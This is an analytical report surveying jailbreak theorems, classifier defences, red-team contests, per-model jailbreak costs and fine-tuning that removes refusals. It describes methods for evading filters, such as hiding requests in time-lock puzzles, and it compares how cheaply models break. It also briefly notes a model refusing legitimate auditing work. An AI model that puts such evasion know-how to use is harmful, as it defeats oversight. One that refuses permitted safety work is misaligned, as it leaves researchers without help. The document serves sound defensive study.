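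Developers can narrow both gaps by training on more varied requests and by teaching models to put safety first when goals conflict. Neither method is guaranteed to work, and stronger safety training tends to make a model refuse harmless requests more often.

### Whether a way round always exists

People who hold a model's weights could, at worst, redo all of post-training with their own examples. A developer can make removal harder, as tamper-resistance methods aim to do, but can hardly rule it out. Users of a hosted model can change only the prompt, so the question there is whether a prompt that gets past the model's refusals will always exist.

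Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved that one does, under certain assumptions. They score every sentence for some behaviour, from −1 for very bad to +1 for very good, and treat the model as a blend of two sources of text:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

Here P₋ is a badly behaved source, P₊ is a well-behaved one, and α is the bad source's share before any prompt. Training may make α tiny, but the theorem requires it to be above zero. The bad source must also stay bad after any prompt, with an average score no higher than some negative number γ. Finally, the two sources must remain distinguishable, however long the text already is. This means that when the next sentence is drawn from P₋, the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under P₋ to its probability under P₊ must average at least some positive number β.

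If all this holds, then for any small number ε there is a prompt that brings the average score of the model's next sentence below γ + ε. The prompt needs no more than about this many sentences:

(1/β)(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

The proof uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. A prompt is evidence about which source the text is coming from. After a prompt s, the odds that the model continues from the bad source are

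α/(1 − α) × P₋(s)/P₊(s)

If α is one in a million and β is 5, each sentence typical of the bad source multiplies the odds of bad behaviour by about 148. Three such sentences raise those odds from one in a million to roughly three to one. For an ε of 0.1, the formula gives a limit of four sentences. Making the bad source a thousand times rarer would add fewer than two more, because the length grows only with the logarithm of 1/α.

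Wolf and colleagues extend the result to some common safeguards. If the operator puts safety instructions before the conversation, the user needs a longer prompt, and the extra length is proportional to the length of those instructions. If the operator generates n answers and shows only the best behaved, the extra length grows with the logarithm of n. In a conversation, the model's refusals become part of the text and count as evidence for the good source, so the user has to write more to outweigh them.

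They also tried the idea on Llama 2 13B Chat, using political and personal attitudes such as agreeableness and opposition to immigration. A few sentences were enough to change the model's answers. To write those sentences, however, they needed a stand-in for the bad source, since they acknowledge that the real one inside a model is not accessible. They made the stand-in by fine-tuning a copy of the model.

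The theorem applies only if some fixed share of a model's bad behaviour stays bad for ever. People sometimes leave this condition out and summarise the theorem as saying that some prompt can bring out any behaviour with a non-zero probability. Suppose that whenever a model's text turns bad, it has a 10 per cent chance of recovering permanently at each sentence, whatever the prompt. The chance that it is still behaving badly after 50 sentences is about half of one per cent, and keeps falling towards zero. This model has a non-zero probability of behaving badly, but it contains no bad source of the kind the theorem needs. Qi and colleagues took a step towards such a model by training one to recover from harmful text. Nobody has shown that a real model recovers from every possible prompt, and the results in the table suggest that theirs did not.

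Developers could rely on a filter, accepting that the model itself will sometimes fail. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved a limit on this approach too, in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*. Their main theorem depends on time-lock puzzles, which seal a message cryptographically so that anyone can open it, but only after a set amount of computing. In the classic version, opening the message requires squaring a number, keeping the remainder after dividing by a large number n, and repeating this a great many times. As far as cryptographers know, using more computers at once does not speed this up. The person who sealed the message can take a shortcut because they chose the two prime numbers whose product is n.

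Ball and colleagues prove that, for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there exist a model and a source of harmful prompts for it such that no filter much faster than the model can tell the harmful prompts from the innocent ones. Their proof hides a harmful request in a time-lock puzzle, then hides the puzzle in the seemingly random word choices of an ordinary-looking prompt. The model has enough time to solve the puzzle and act on the request, but the filter does not. If the filter could still detect these prompts, the puzzle would not be secure, and the proof assumes that it is. A related theorem covers filters on answers, including filters with more computing power than the model, for cases where it is itself very hard to judge whether an answer is harmful.

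Ball and colleagues conclude that nobody can make a model safe using only filters that cannot see inside it. Their proof does not establish this for the models people use today. They prove only that there is a model for which filtering fails, and the one they construct looks for hidden puzzles, solves them and follows the instructions inside. They admit that this is contrived, but reply that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked contrived at first, and cite the theft of more than $60 million from Ethereum smart contracts in 2016. The warning is fair, but it is not evidence that a commercial chatbot has this weakness.

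The theorem also does not apply to a classifier that reads the model's internal activity, or to a checking model roughly as powerful as the one it checks. Someone who reviews conversations afterwards, with as much computing time as the model had, could also solve the puzzle. (Ball and colleagues have another version of the theorem that covers this case, but it requires the model to share a secret key with the attacker.) The practical lesson is similar to the one Wei and colleagues drew in 2023, that a filter that uses little computing power gives poor protection for a much more capable model.

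Neither theorem covers how much work it takes to find a prompt that succeeds. Even a short prompt can be hard to find, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10³⁷⁶ possible texts of 80 tokens (roughly four sentences). Attackers can narrow the search, however. Someone with the weights can calculate which changes to a prompt make a harmful answer more likely. Users of a hosted model usually have to learn from its replies, and a filter that blocks most attempts gives them less to learn from.

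The theorems also establish little about how widely a prompt works. Wolf and colleagues consider one behaviour at a time and only the model's next sentence. A prompt that produces one bad sentence may not produce a long, correct set of instructions, and it may fail on the next question in the same subject. A universal jailbreak has to produce full, correct answers to many questions, and the proof does not show that one always exists.

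The proofs also leave out the failed attempts before a successful one, and a user of a hosted model may lose their account over any of them.

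## Prompting a hosted model

Someone who can only send messages to a model has to get past every safeguard between the request and the answer, and the developer can monitor the attempts. The claim that users can reliably get round the safety behaviours of any released model has to hold even under these conditions. Expert testers have got round the safety behaviours of most of the hosted models they have tried, but the time needed has varied widely. One attack took ten minutes to find and another took a hundred hours. Some models have also withstood cheap automated attacks that repeatedly succeeded against others.

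### Refusals and classifiers

The first layer is refusal training, which on its own gives little protection against a practised attacker. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 10,000 generated jailbreak attempts, including many of the most effective kinds then known. Against the model alone, 86 per cent succeeded. The rate fell to 4.4 per cent when classifiers also checked requests and answers.

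The constitution in the name is a list, in ordinary language, of what the model may and may not help with. For example, it allows recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. Claude uses the list to write many example requests and answers, both allowed and forbidden, then translates some of them and rewrites others in the style of known jailbreaks. Anthropic trains the classifiers on these examples and on harmless queries from a contractor, which teach the classifiers not to block ordinary questions. If a new type of attack appears, the company can change the list and retrain the classifiers without changing the model.

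Anthropic tested a prototype for two months and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, defined as a single method that got detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. The 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, and none succeeded. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical in a product. In February 2025, Anthropic opened a classifier-guarded model to public testing for a week, with eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four entrants did in the last two, and Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak.

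Nearly 14,000 people tried the public version, but only 339 got past even one question. Anthropic points out that the trial was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told entrants at once whether an answer contained enough harmful detail, whereas a real attacker could find out only by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although on a live product it could have investigated people who repeatedly triggered them. However, the largest advertised prize was $20,000, and a state or a well-funded group could spend much more and keep trying for much longer than a week.

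*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic then rebuilt the system in three steps. The old output classifier read answers without the requests, so it could miss an answer that looked harmless on its own. Anthropic replaced it with an exchange classifier that reads the request and answer together, but this made the safeguards about 50 per cent more expensive to run. To reduce the cost, the next version ran a small classifier on all traffic and a larger one only on what the small one flagged, which was about a tenth of the total.

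In the final version, the first check is a probe, a simple formula applied to the model's internal activity as it writes. The model already computes that activity, so the probe adds almost no computation. It passes about 5.5 per cent of traffic to a separate classifier, and the system then bases its decision on a weighted average of the two scores. This helps because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes.

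The table shows how each version did against paid testers. A jailbreak counted as serious if it got the model to answer at least six of eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. It counted as universal if it got the model to answer all eight.

| Version | Testers' attempts | Serious jailbreaks | Of which universal | Live requests refused | Computing cost (first version = 100) |
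|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage classifiers | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

By their own estimate, testers took an average of 27 hours to find each of the four universal jailbreaks for the first version. The one for the exchange classifier took 100 hours. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version without finding a universal jailbreak.

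This progress is uncertain. At the first version's rate, testers would have found three or four serious jailbreaks in 198,000 attempts on the final version. They found one, but chance alone would produce a result that low about once in nine such tests. Cunningham and colleagues also changed the model behind the classifiers, the questions and the prizes along the way. The zero for the two-stage version covers only the prize scheme. They acknowledge in a footnote that experts working outside the scheme found universal jailbreaks for that version, though only with substantial effort and automated tools.

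The clearest improvement is in how little extra computing the classifiers need. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the final version adds about 1 per cent to the computing a model needs, compared with 23.7 per cent for the original, so a developer can no longer plausibly say that this kind of protection is too expensive.

### Harmless requests that filters block

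A filter that blocked everything would be perfectly secure, so security figures mean little without the rate of wrongful refusals. Anthropic gives this rate as 0.05 per cent for the new system, 87 per cent lower than the original's 0.38 per cent. But the two figures come from different measurements. The original figure was a rise of 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 conversations, which is too few to rule out chance. When Cunningham and colleagues measured their own version of the older system on live traffic, it refused 0.073 per cent of requests. The new system's rate is about a third lower than that, and both intermediate versions refused fewer requests than the final one.

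An average of one refusal in 2,000 requests understates how often Claude refuses the biologists and chemists who ask about pathogens, because most people never do. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) gives some idea of how often these specialists might be refused. BioTIER is a set of 542 biology prompts written by specialists with PhD-level expertise. Some are hazardous enough that a model should refuse them for general users, and others are harmless or close to the boundary. On October 29, 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 answered only 37.3 per cent of the harmless and borderline prompts. A week later it answered 56.7 per cent of them, while still refusing about 99 per cent of the hazardous ones.

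Anthropic had therefore been blocking many requests with no measurable gain in safety, at least on this test. Even after the change, more than four in ten of the harmless and borderline prompts went unanswered. SecureBio chose some of these prompts because they are borderline, so a student asking ordinary homework questions would get answers more often. BioTIER measures refusals, not resistance to jailbreaks, and a looser filter may be easier to jailbreak in ways that a fixed set of prompts does not reveal.

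### Bans, identity checks and repairs

Filters check one exchange at a time, so operators also monitor what customers do over days or weeks. *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI's November 2026 account of its precautions, lists monitoring alongside the safeguards that block answers. OpenAI may also send a suspicious request to a safer or less capable model, SC Media reports, and it has banned accounts it linked to hacking groups, some of them state-sponsored.

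A ban makes further answers harder to get only if something, such as an identity check, stops the user from simply opening another account.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research to apply for Mythos, the version with looser safeguards, through two verification programmes. Because legitimate researchers can get access this way, Anthropic can keep the filters strict for everyone else. The scheme's weak point is that an attacker who steals a verified account, or works for a verified organisation, has fewer safeguards to defeat.

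The other great advantage of keeping the weights is that the developer can repair a model's safeguards after release. Researchers at Amazon found the Fable 5 jailbreak that led to the suspension in June 2026. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that they got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to supply code that exploits one. The government lifted its restrictions after 19 days, and Fable 5 went back on sale the next day with the new classifier. When the classifier blocks a request, another model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. Staff from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, called them "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic also opened a scheme for security researchers to report further jailbreaks.

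The classifier's success rate of over 99 per cent applies to the technique that Amazon reported. It is good evidence that a developer can block a known bypass in under three weeks, but it doesn't show how many unknown ones remain. What counts as a bypass can also change. Anthropic lets every user of Fable 5.1, released in September, look for vulnerabilities in source code, so some of what required a jailbreak in June now seems to be normal use.

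Developers can also tighten safeguards after release or loosen them, deliberately or not. SecureBio found that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro went from refusing 46 per cent of the hazardous biology prompts to refusing 74 per cent. Software outside the model blocked almost all of the prompts refused in the later test, which suggests that Google had added or tightened a filter. The refusal rate of SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 fell from 88.5 per cent in early October 2026 to about 80 per cent a month later. A test on the day of release would have missed both changes.

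### How long experts need

An attacker with a serious project needs answers to many questions, and a universal jailbreak can get them. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies describes how a team at the UK's AI Security Institute has spent years looking for such jailbreaks, with the cooperation of most leading developers.

According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the team has found a jailbreak for every system it has tested. The jailbroken systems' answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. If "reliably" means that some expert can find a way past the safeguards, this is about the strongest evidence there could be for the first premise.

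The same tests suggest that some models are getting harder to jailbreak. The institute compared two leading systems released six months apart, both with safeguards against biological misuse. An expert broke the first system's safeguards in ten minutes, using a publicly known weakness. Breaking the second's took more than seven hours and required a new universal jailbreak, which the institute expects would take a novice far longer to develop. Between the two releases, several companies had improved their refusal training, added real-time monitoring, and put more effort into finding and fixing universal jailbreaks.

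Seven hours is about one working day, so the second system would have delayed a determined expert but not stopped one. The institute sees some value in delay because it creates an adaptation buffer, or time for society to prepare before a dangerous capability becomes cheap and widely available. The forty-fold increase also comes from comparing just two systems in one of the most heavily defended subjects. The institute found that basic jailbreaks anyone could look up still worked on some other recent releases.

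Protection outside biology was usually much weaker, even in the same model. One reason is that developers build some monitors to detect only one kind of misuse. Another is that some subjects are easier to filter than others. Few people have an innocent reason to ask how to make a pathogen more dangerous, so a developer can block such requests without annoying many customers. But security engineers look for software flaws every day, and a filter strict enough to stop a criminal from finding them would also stop the engineers. Protection was uneven even within a subject, and some models answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak.

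The institute tested whether more capable models are harder to fool, using attacks from a public contest that it ran with the security company Gray Swan in March and April 2025. Participants tried to make AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools, do any of 44 harmful things. Gray Swan (2025) counted 1.8 million attempts and 62,000 successes against 22 models. The institute then took a selection of these attacks and compared their success rate on each model with that model's score on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions.

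Capability and robustness had almost no connection. In a straight-line fit, differences in capability accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). The institute concludes that robustness depends mostly on how much effort and money a developer puts into safeguards. It adds that a capable model can even be easier to attack if the model monitoring it is weaker, the problem *Jailbroken* described in 2023.

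### The cost of finding a universal jailbreak

How long it takes to jailbreak a model depends on the expert, so results from different testers are hard to compare. FAR.AI, the group behind the "evil twin" warning about fine-tunable models, automated much of the attack so that it could use the same one on every model. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from published papers, code repositories and online forums, and built a toolkit that can combine them in more than 100 million ways. They drew 1,000 combinations at random and had experts put together another 500.

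In July 2026 they tried these combinations on four leading models, with harmful requests in five fields: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and hacking. They counted a combination as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than three quarters of the requests in at least one field. They used the results of the random search to estimate how much an attacker with the toolkit would have to spend to find one.

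| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | In 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

Even a demanding version of the first premise is nearly true for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. More than three quarters of the experts' combinations were universal jailbreaks for Grok, and an attacker interested only in hacking could expect to find one by random search for about $24. That price excludes the work of building the toolkit, but some of the successful attacks used techniques that a person could find on public sites in about fifteen minutes, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's summary of the project.

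The $14,000 figure is an estimate of the least an attacker would probably have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, if one exists among the combinations. Timm and colleagues calculated it because no combination they tried worked on Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. It depends partly on how long they searched, so a search twice as long that also found nothing would have given a higher figure for the same models.

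The test also excluded attacks that adapt to the target's replies, which Timm and colleagues describe as powerful but often more complex and expensive. FAR.AI deliberately held back some other attacks too. It calls the leaderboard a floor and says that a model is not certified secure just because the test found no universal jailbreak for it. The result is therefore consistent with the UK institute's record of breaking everything it tests. The institute's experts do adapt their attacks, and CNAS reported that they had a jailbreak for single exchanges with Fable 5 within hours. Together, the two results suggest that cheap recombination of known techniques no longer works against the best-defended models, but that skilled and persistent people can still make progress.

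FAR.AI's results also fit the institute's view that robustness depends on a developer's effort. Earlier models from the two stronger companies, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, had no universal jailbreaks in this test either. Grok 4.5 was safer than Grok 4.3 in biology, where the number of expert combinations that worked fell from ten to zero, but in every other field about as many combinations worked as before, or more. FAR.AI says that every weakness it found belongs to a known class of attack that other developers already defend against.

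This unevenness matters because the premise is about any released model. If Fable 5 refuses a request, an attacker can try Gemini or Grok, and Timm and colleagues warn that terrorists could do the same. One company's filters protect the public only against people who need that company's model, perhaps because no other model is capable enough. In July 2026, an attacker who could make do with Grok 4.5 had little reason to spend thousands of dollars on Fable.

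### From break rates to an attacker's chances

Many published results are simple break rates, which count single prohibited answers rather than reusable methods. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that one attempt succeeds, using both single messages and longer conversations. Among models released in November 2026, the rate for requests about biological weapons was 2.9 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 3.3 per cent for its GPT-6.2 Sol and 6.2 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. The rates for chemical weapons were lower, at 1.4, 2.3 and 5.7 per cent respectively.

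Gray Swan also held a public contest from November 16 to 27, in which 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to models whose names they did not know. They got 157,308 breaks, a rate of 2.8 per cent of messages. Rates for individual models ranged from 0.3 per cent for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4 per cent for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Because the contest counted every message as an attempt, its rates are not directly comparable with those for weapons requests.

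Even at the lower of these rates, an attacker who keeps trying can have a good chance of success. If each try is independent and breaks the model with probability p, the chance of at least one break in n tries is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At GPT-6.2 Astra's break rate in biology, 2.9 per cent, that chance is about 50 per cent after 24 tries and 95 per cent after 100.

That calculation lets the attacker go on for ever. Suppose instead that each failed try leads the operator to close the account with probability d. Call the chance of ever succeeding S. Either the first try works, with probability p, or it fails and the account survives, with probability (1 − p)(1 − d), and the attacker is back at the start with the same chance S. So

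S = p + (1 − p)(1 − d)S

which gives

S = p/(p + d − pd)

If each attempt has a 2.9 per cent chance of success (p) and the operator closes the account after 10 per cent of failures (d), the attacker has about a 23 per cent chance of succeeding before losing the account (S). The attacker makes eight attempts on average before succeeding or losing the account. If the operator closes accounts after only 1 per cent of failures, the attacker's chance of success rises to 75 per cent.

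It also matters whether a banned user can come back. An attacker who uses 12 accounts, one after another, again has about a 96 per cent chance of at least one success. Halving the break rate would reduce that to 81 per cent, while an identity check that held the attacker to a single account would reduce it to 23 per cent. Making new accounts hard to get may therefore do more good than modestly improving the filters.

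A project that needs several answers is much harder. An attacker with one account has a chance of S⁵, or about 0.06 per cent, of getting five prohibited answers before the operator closes the account. If the attacker has a universal jailbreak that works on three tries in four, the same formula gives a 97 per cent chance of getting one answer and an 85 per cent chance of getting all five. A model with a break rate of a few per cent can therefore still be of little use for a long project, as long as nobody has a universal jailbreak for it.

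Neither formula describes real attacks very well, because both assume that every try has the same chance of success. The November contest is strong evidence against that. If every message had had the same 2.8 per cent chance, anyone who sent 100 would have had a 94 per cent chance of at least one break. The average participant sent more than 1,200, yet only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants got any. A few very active people may have sent most of the messages, but skill must also account for much of the difference. In the extreme case, 3 per cent of attackers would succeed every time and the rest never would. The break rate would then be 3 per cent, but even a hundred tries would not help the other 97 per cent of attackers.

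The chance of success also changes during an attack. Skilled attackers learn from each refusal, so their chance rises, at least until the developer notices and repairs the weakness. Contest entrants usually learn quickly whether they have succeeded, but a criminal may not be able to tell a correct answer from a wrong one that sounds confident, and so may stop too early or continue after getting the useful answer.

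The chance of losing the account is even harder to estimate. An operator may close an account days later, after a review, by which time the attacker has what they wanted. It may also catch a successful attempt, which the formula treats as safe. A 10 per cent chance of closure after each blocked request would also be harsh on innocent users. If Opus 5.5 declined a biologist's questions as often as it declined SecureBio's harmless and borderline prompts in November, the biologist would lose their account after about 23 questions on average. Operators therefore have to look for suspicious patterns over many requests, which gives a careful attacker more tries than the example allows.

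## Fine-tuning through a developer's service

Training can weaken a hosted model's refusals, so a customer who can train the model does not need a prompt that gets past them. Some customers weaken them deliberately, to get a model that answers anything. Others only want a model that writes in their house style or knows their products, and they lose some of its refusals without noticing.

### Deliberate removal

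In 2023, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through the company's own service, and also trained Meta's open-weight Llama-2-Chat. Ten harmful examples were enough to make both models answer most harmful requests, according to the team's summary for policymakers, Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024). Training GPT-3.5 Turbo cost less than $0.20. The tuned models also helped with tasks the examples had not covered, such as writing malicious software. The training had apparently removed refusals in general and taught the models little that was new.

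The team concluded that a fine-tuning service brings the risk of a hosted model much closer to that of an open-weight one. That was a fair reading of the result for refusals. But the altered copy never leaves the developer's computers, so the developer can still inspect it, filter its answers and switch it off.

The first defence is to screen the uploaded examples and reject harmful ones. Two studies, *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs* (Davies, Winsor and colleagues, UK AI Security Institute) and *Illusory Safety* (FAR.AI, 2025), found that leading companies' checks did not reliably stop customers from removing a model's refusals.

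A developer can also mix safety examples into the customer's data, or test the finished copy before anyone can use it. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a log from OpenAI's service. In the log, OpenAI checks a new copy against its usage policies for 13 minutes before enabling it.

The developer's filters and account checks still apply once the tuned copy is in use. While Fraser and colleagues were testing their tuned copies with a standard set of unsafe requests, OpenAI warned them that it had flagged their account for political campaigning. They could not resolve this before their deadline, so they dropped ten questions about political beliefs from the test.

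Testing the finished copy with a standard set of harmful questions can miss misbehaviour that appears only under conditions the copy's owner chose. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, tried to solve this with an AI agent that investigates each training job separately. The agent can read the training examples or a summary of them, question the original model and the tuned copy side by side, and run a benchmark of 330 harmful requests. It can also adapt the benchmark to anything suspicious it has seen in the data. It then gives the job a risk score from 0 to 10, and the developer decides what score is high enough to block the copy.

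The agent was Claude Sonnet 4 with instructions but no extra training. Egler and colleagues could not use the stronger Opus 4 because its safeguards made it refuse to engage with material about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. They tested the agent on eight harmful fine-tuned models and five harmless ones, all trained through OpenAI's service, and audited each model 20 times. Ordinary content filters had passed the training data for all eight harmful models. With the threshold set to allow false alarms in 1 per cent of audits, the agent caught a harmful model 56.2 per cent of the time. An agent that could only run the standard benchmark caught one 19.4 per cent of the time.

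The 1 per cent figure rests on very little data, a single false alarm in 100 audits (20 on each of five harmless models). When Egler and colleagues allowed no false alarms, the same agent caught only 6.2 per cent, although an agent with fewer tools caught 45.3 per cent.

Even with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, most alarms can be false when very few customers are malicious. Suppose a developer runs 100,000 training jobs a year, of which 100 are malicious. At the published rates, the agent would catch 56 of the malicious jobs and flag 999 harmless ones, so about 19 in 20 alarms would be false. Staff could review the thousand or so flagged jobs, but the developer could hardly reject them all automatically. The customers behind the 44 malicious jobs that the agent missed would still have to get their answers past the filters.

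### Which companies still offer it

The strongest defence is not to offer fine-tuning, or to offer it only to certain customers. OpenAI has already closed its self-serve service to new customers, so an attacker would need the account of an organisation that has used it before. On January 14, 2027, OpenAI will also shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 and every fine-tuned copy of them. It will stop accepting new training jobs eight days earlier, so a copy trained at the last moment will run for little more than a week unless the customer can arrange dedicated computing capacity.

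Amazon's cloud business, AWS, has offered fine-tuning of Anthropic's models. AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) calls Amazon's service the only fully managed one for tuning Claude, and covers only Claude 3 Haiku, then Anthropic's smallest model. AWS still lists that model as tunable, along with several of Amazon's own Nova models.

Google has gone further than the other two. In April 2026 a customer with a tuned copy of Gemini 2.5 Pro asked on Google's forum how to plan a move to newer models when none of them could yet be tuned (*When will supervised fine-tuning be available for Gemini 3.x models*). By June, Google's documentation listed Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as tunable, according to StreamingMeme's *Google Cloud opens supervised fine-tuning for Gemini 3.5 Flash and Pro* (2026). The only Pro model the article names is the older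 Gemini 2.5 Pro, despite its headline.

In late 2026, none of these three companies appears to let ordinary customers fine-tune its strongest model. Customers can still pay for help tuning open-weight models. For example, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock reinforcement fine-tuning* (2026) announces a service for OpenAI's gpt-oss and the Chinese Qwen models. Anyone can already download and alter those models, so the service adds more convenience than danger.

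### Losing refusals by accident

Fraser and colleagues think most well-meaning businesses are probably unaware that fine-tuning can make a model less safe. To measure the effect, they took two small open-weight models, Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B, and trained them on two popular collections of everyday questions and answers, with anything about safety left out. They did each training run five times, using a different random seed each time, a number that determines chance details such as the order of the examples. They saved a copy of the model after each of five passes through the data. They tested 150 copies, including those from a follow-up experiment, with 440 unsafe requests.

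In every case the tuned copies complied with many more of the requests than the original did, but how many more varied by chance. After four passes through one collection, two Llama copies that differed only in their random seed complied with 73 and 82 per cent of the requests. One copy also responded inconsistently when given the same request for racist abuse twice, refusing the first time and complying the second.

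The follow-up experiment tested whether the damage comes from training itself or from the content of the examples. Fraser and colleagues had Llama answer the same everyday questions, then trained it on its own answers. It lost far less of its safety than it had when trained on answers written by people. The damage therefore seems to come mostly from content that is new to the model, which fits Ji and colleagues' theory that unfamiliar data quickly overwrites a thin layer of safety training.

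They got the opposite result from OpenAI's service. Fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o mini were on average safer than the original, apparently because OpenAI had added safeguards during or after training. Outsiders cannot tell which safeguards it used. When the fine-tuned copies did comply, they sometimes produced threats and insults that the original had not. In 2023, harmless training through OpenAI's service had made GPT-3.5 Turbo less safe. The change since then suggests that a developer that hosts the copies can prevent much of the accidental damage.

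Results for businesses' own tuned models are mixed. *Safety Drift After Fine-Tuning* (Khan, Winecoff and colleagues, 2026) examined 100 models, including widely used medical and legal ones. Harmless fine-tuning often changed safety test results a lot, but a model frequently improved on one test and got worse on another. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) reports that the medical model UltraMedical was consistently safer than the model it came from, while three other medical models, Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe, were less safe than theirs.

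Fine-tuning can greatly weaken a model's safety behaviours. In *The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning*, researchers trained models with up to 8 billion weights on 5,000 real exchanges between a booking service and its customers. The share of unsafe requests that the models firmly refused fell from an average of 42.6 per cent to single digits, and the damage was worst when the messages contained personal information. *SafeTune* (2026) covers 16 combinations of model and subject, and the refusal rate changed by as much as 64.5 percentage points. Training on computer code hardly affected one model but changed others, so the subject of the training data is not enough to predict the result.

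### Lost safety or lost ability

Some of this apparent damage may come from the tests. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained four open-weight models on several tasks and checked whether their answers still made sense and were safe. They asked 1,840 unsafe questions and used another AI model, Llama Guard, to judge the answers. The table gives the percentage of answers it flagged as harmful, using the copy of each model that performed best at its task.

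| Model | Before tuning | Maths problems | Science with reasoning | Multiple-choice science | True-or-false questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 9.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 | 10.7 | 17.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 6.5 | 7.8 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 27.0 | 8.5 | 14.2 | 48.7 | 5.2 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 6.8 | 7.0 | 5.7 | 35.8 | 7.1 |

The two highest figures, 48.7 and 35.8 per cent, both come from models trained on multiple-choice questions. Vishnubhotla and colleagues read the answers and found that these models had learned to reply to nearly everything with a single letter. Llama Guard, which judged the replies, wrongly flagged many of them as harmful, although answering "C" to a question about weapons gives the user no help. The models had lost the ability to hold a conversation, which the scores recorded as a loss of safety.

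The table is much less alarming without those two figures. The smallest model got somewhat worse on every task, the two 8-billion-parameter models changed little, and Qwen 3 4B became much safer on three of the four tasks.

The outcome also depended on the choice of questions and the definition of safety. After training on maths problems, Llama 3.1 8B was safer than the original on one standard set of unsafe questions and less safe on another. Llama Guard checks for harmful content, while the judge used by Fraser and colleagues checks whether the model did what the user wanted. Between the first and fifth passes through a set of everyday instructions, the smallest Llama model produced harmful content less often but complied more often. A model can comply with a nasty request in a harmless way. When asked for insults to use on a relative at dinner, one of Fraser's tuned models produced a bland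 remark about the economy, which the judge counted as compliance.

These problems weaken any single estimate of how much safety a model loses from a harmless training job, but they do not account for the losses. Fraser and colleagues trained their models on ordinary written answers, which are much less likely to make a model reply in single letters, and compliance rose in every run. The booking-service study also reports a shift towards harmful answers, not just fewer refusals. It is reasonable to conclude that harmless fine-tuning often weakens refusals in small models, though nobody can predict well by how much. There is much less evidence for large hosted models.

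### Removing the examples that do the damage

Content filters check whether a training example looks harmful. *GradShield* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes checking what the example would do to the model. The method is for companies that run fine-tuning services.

1. The company trains a copy on all the customer's data and tests its safety. If the copy passes, the customer gets it and the process ends.
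2. If the copy fails, the company goes back to the original model and calculates how much each example would reduce its safety.
3. It removes the examples with the worst scores. To choose the cut-off, a program looks at how the scores are spread and whether they fall into two groups, one of them presumably harmful.
4. It trains a new copy on the remaining examples, then tests that copy for both safety and usefulness. If the copy is still unsafe, the program removes more examples. If it has become useless, the program puts some back. After a set number of failures, the company rejects the job.

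The score in the second step comes from comparing two directions of change in the weights. Training on an example x shifts the weights slightly, by −ηg, where g is the gradient (the direction in which the model's error on x rises fastest) and η is a small step size. Let S be a measure of safety, and let ∇S be the direction in which it rises fastest. The shift then changes S by about

−η(g · ∇S)

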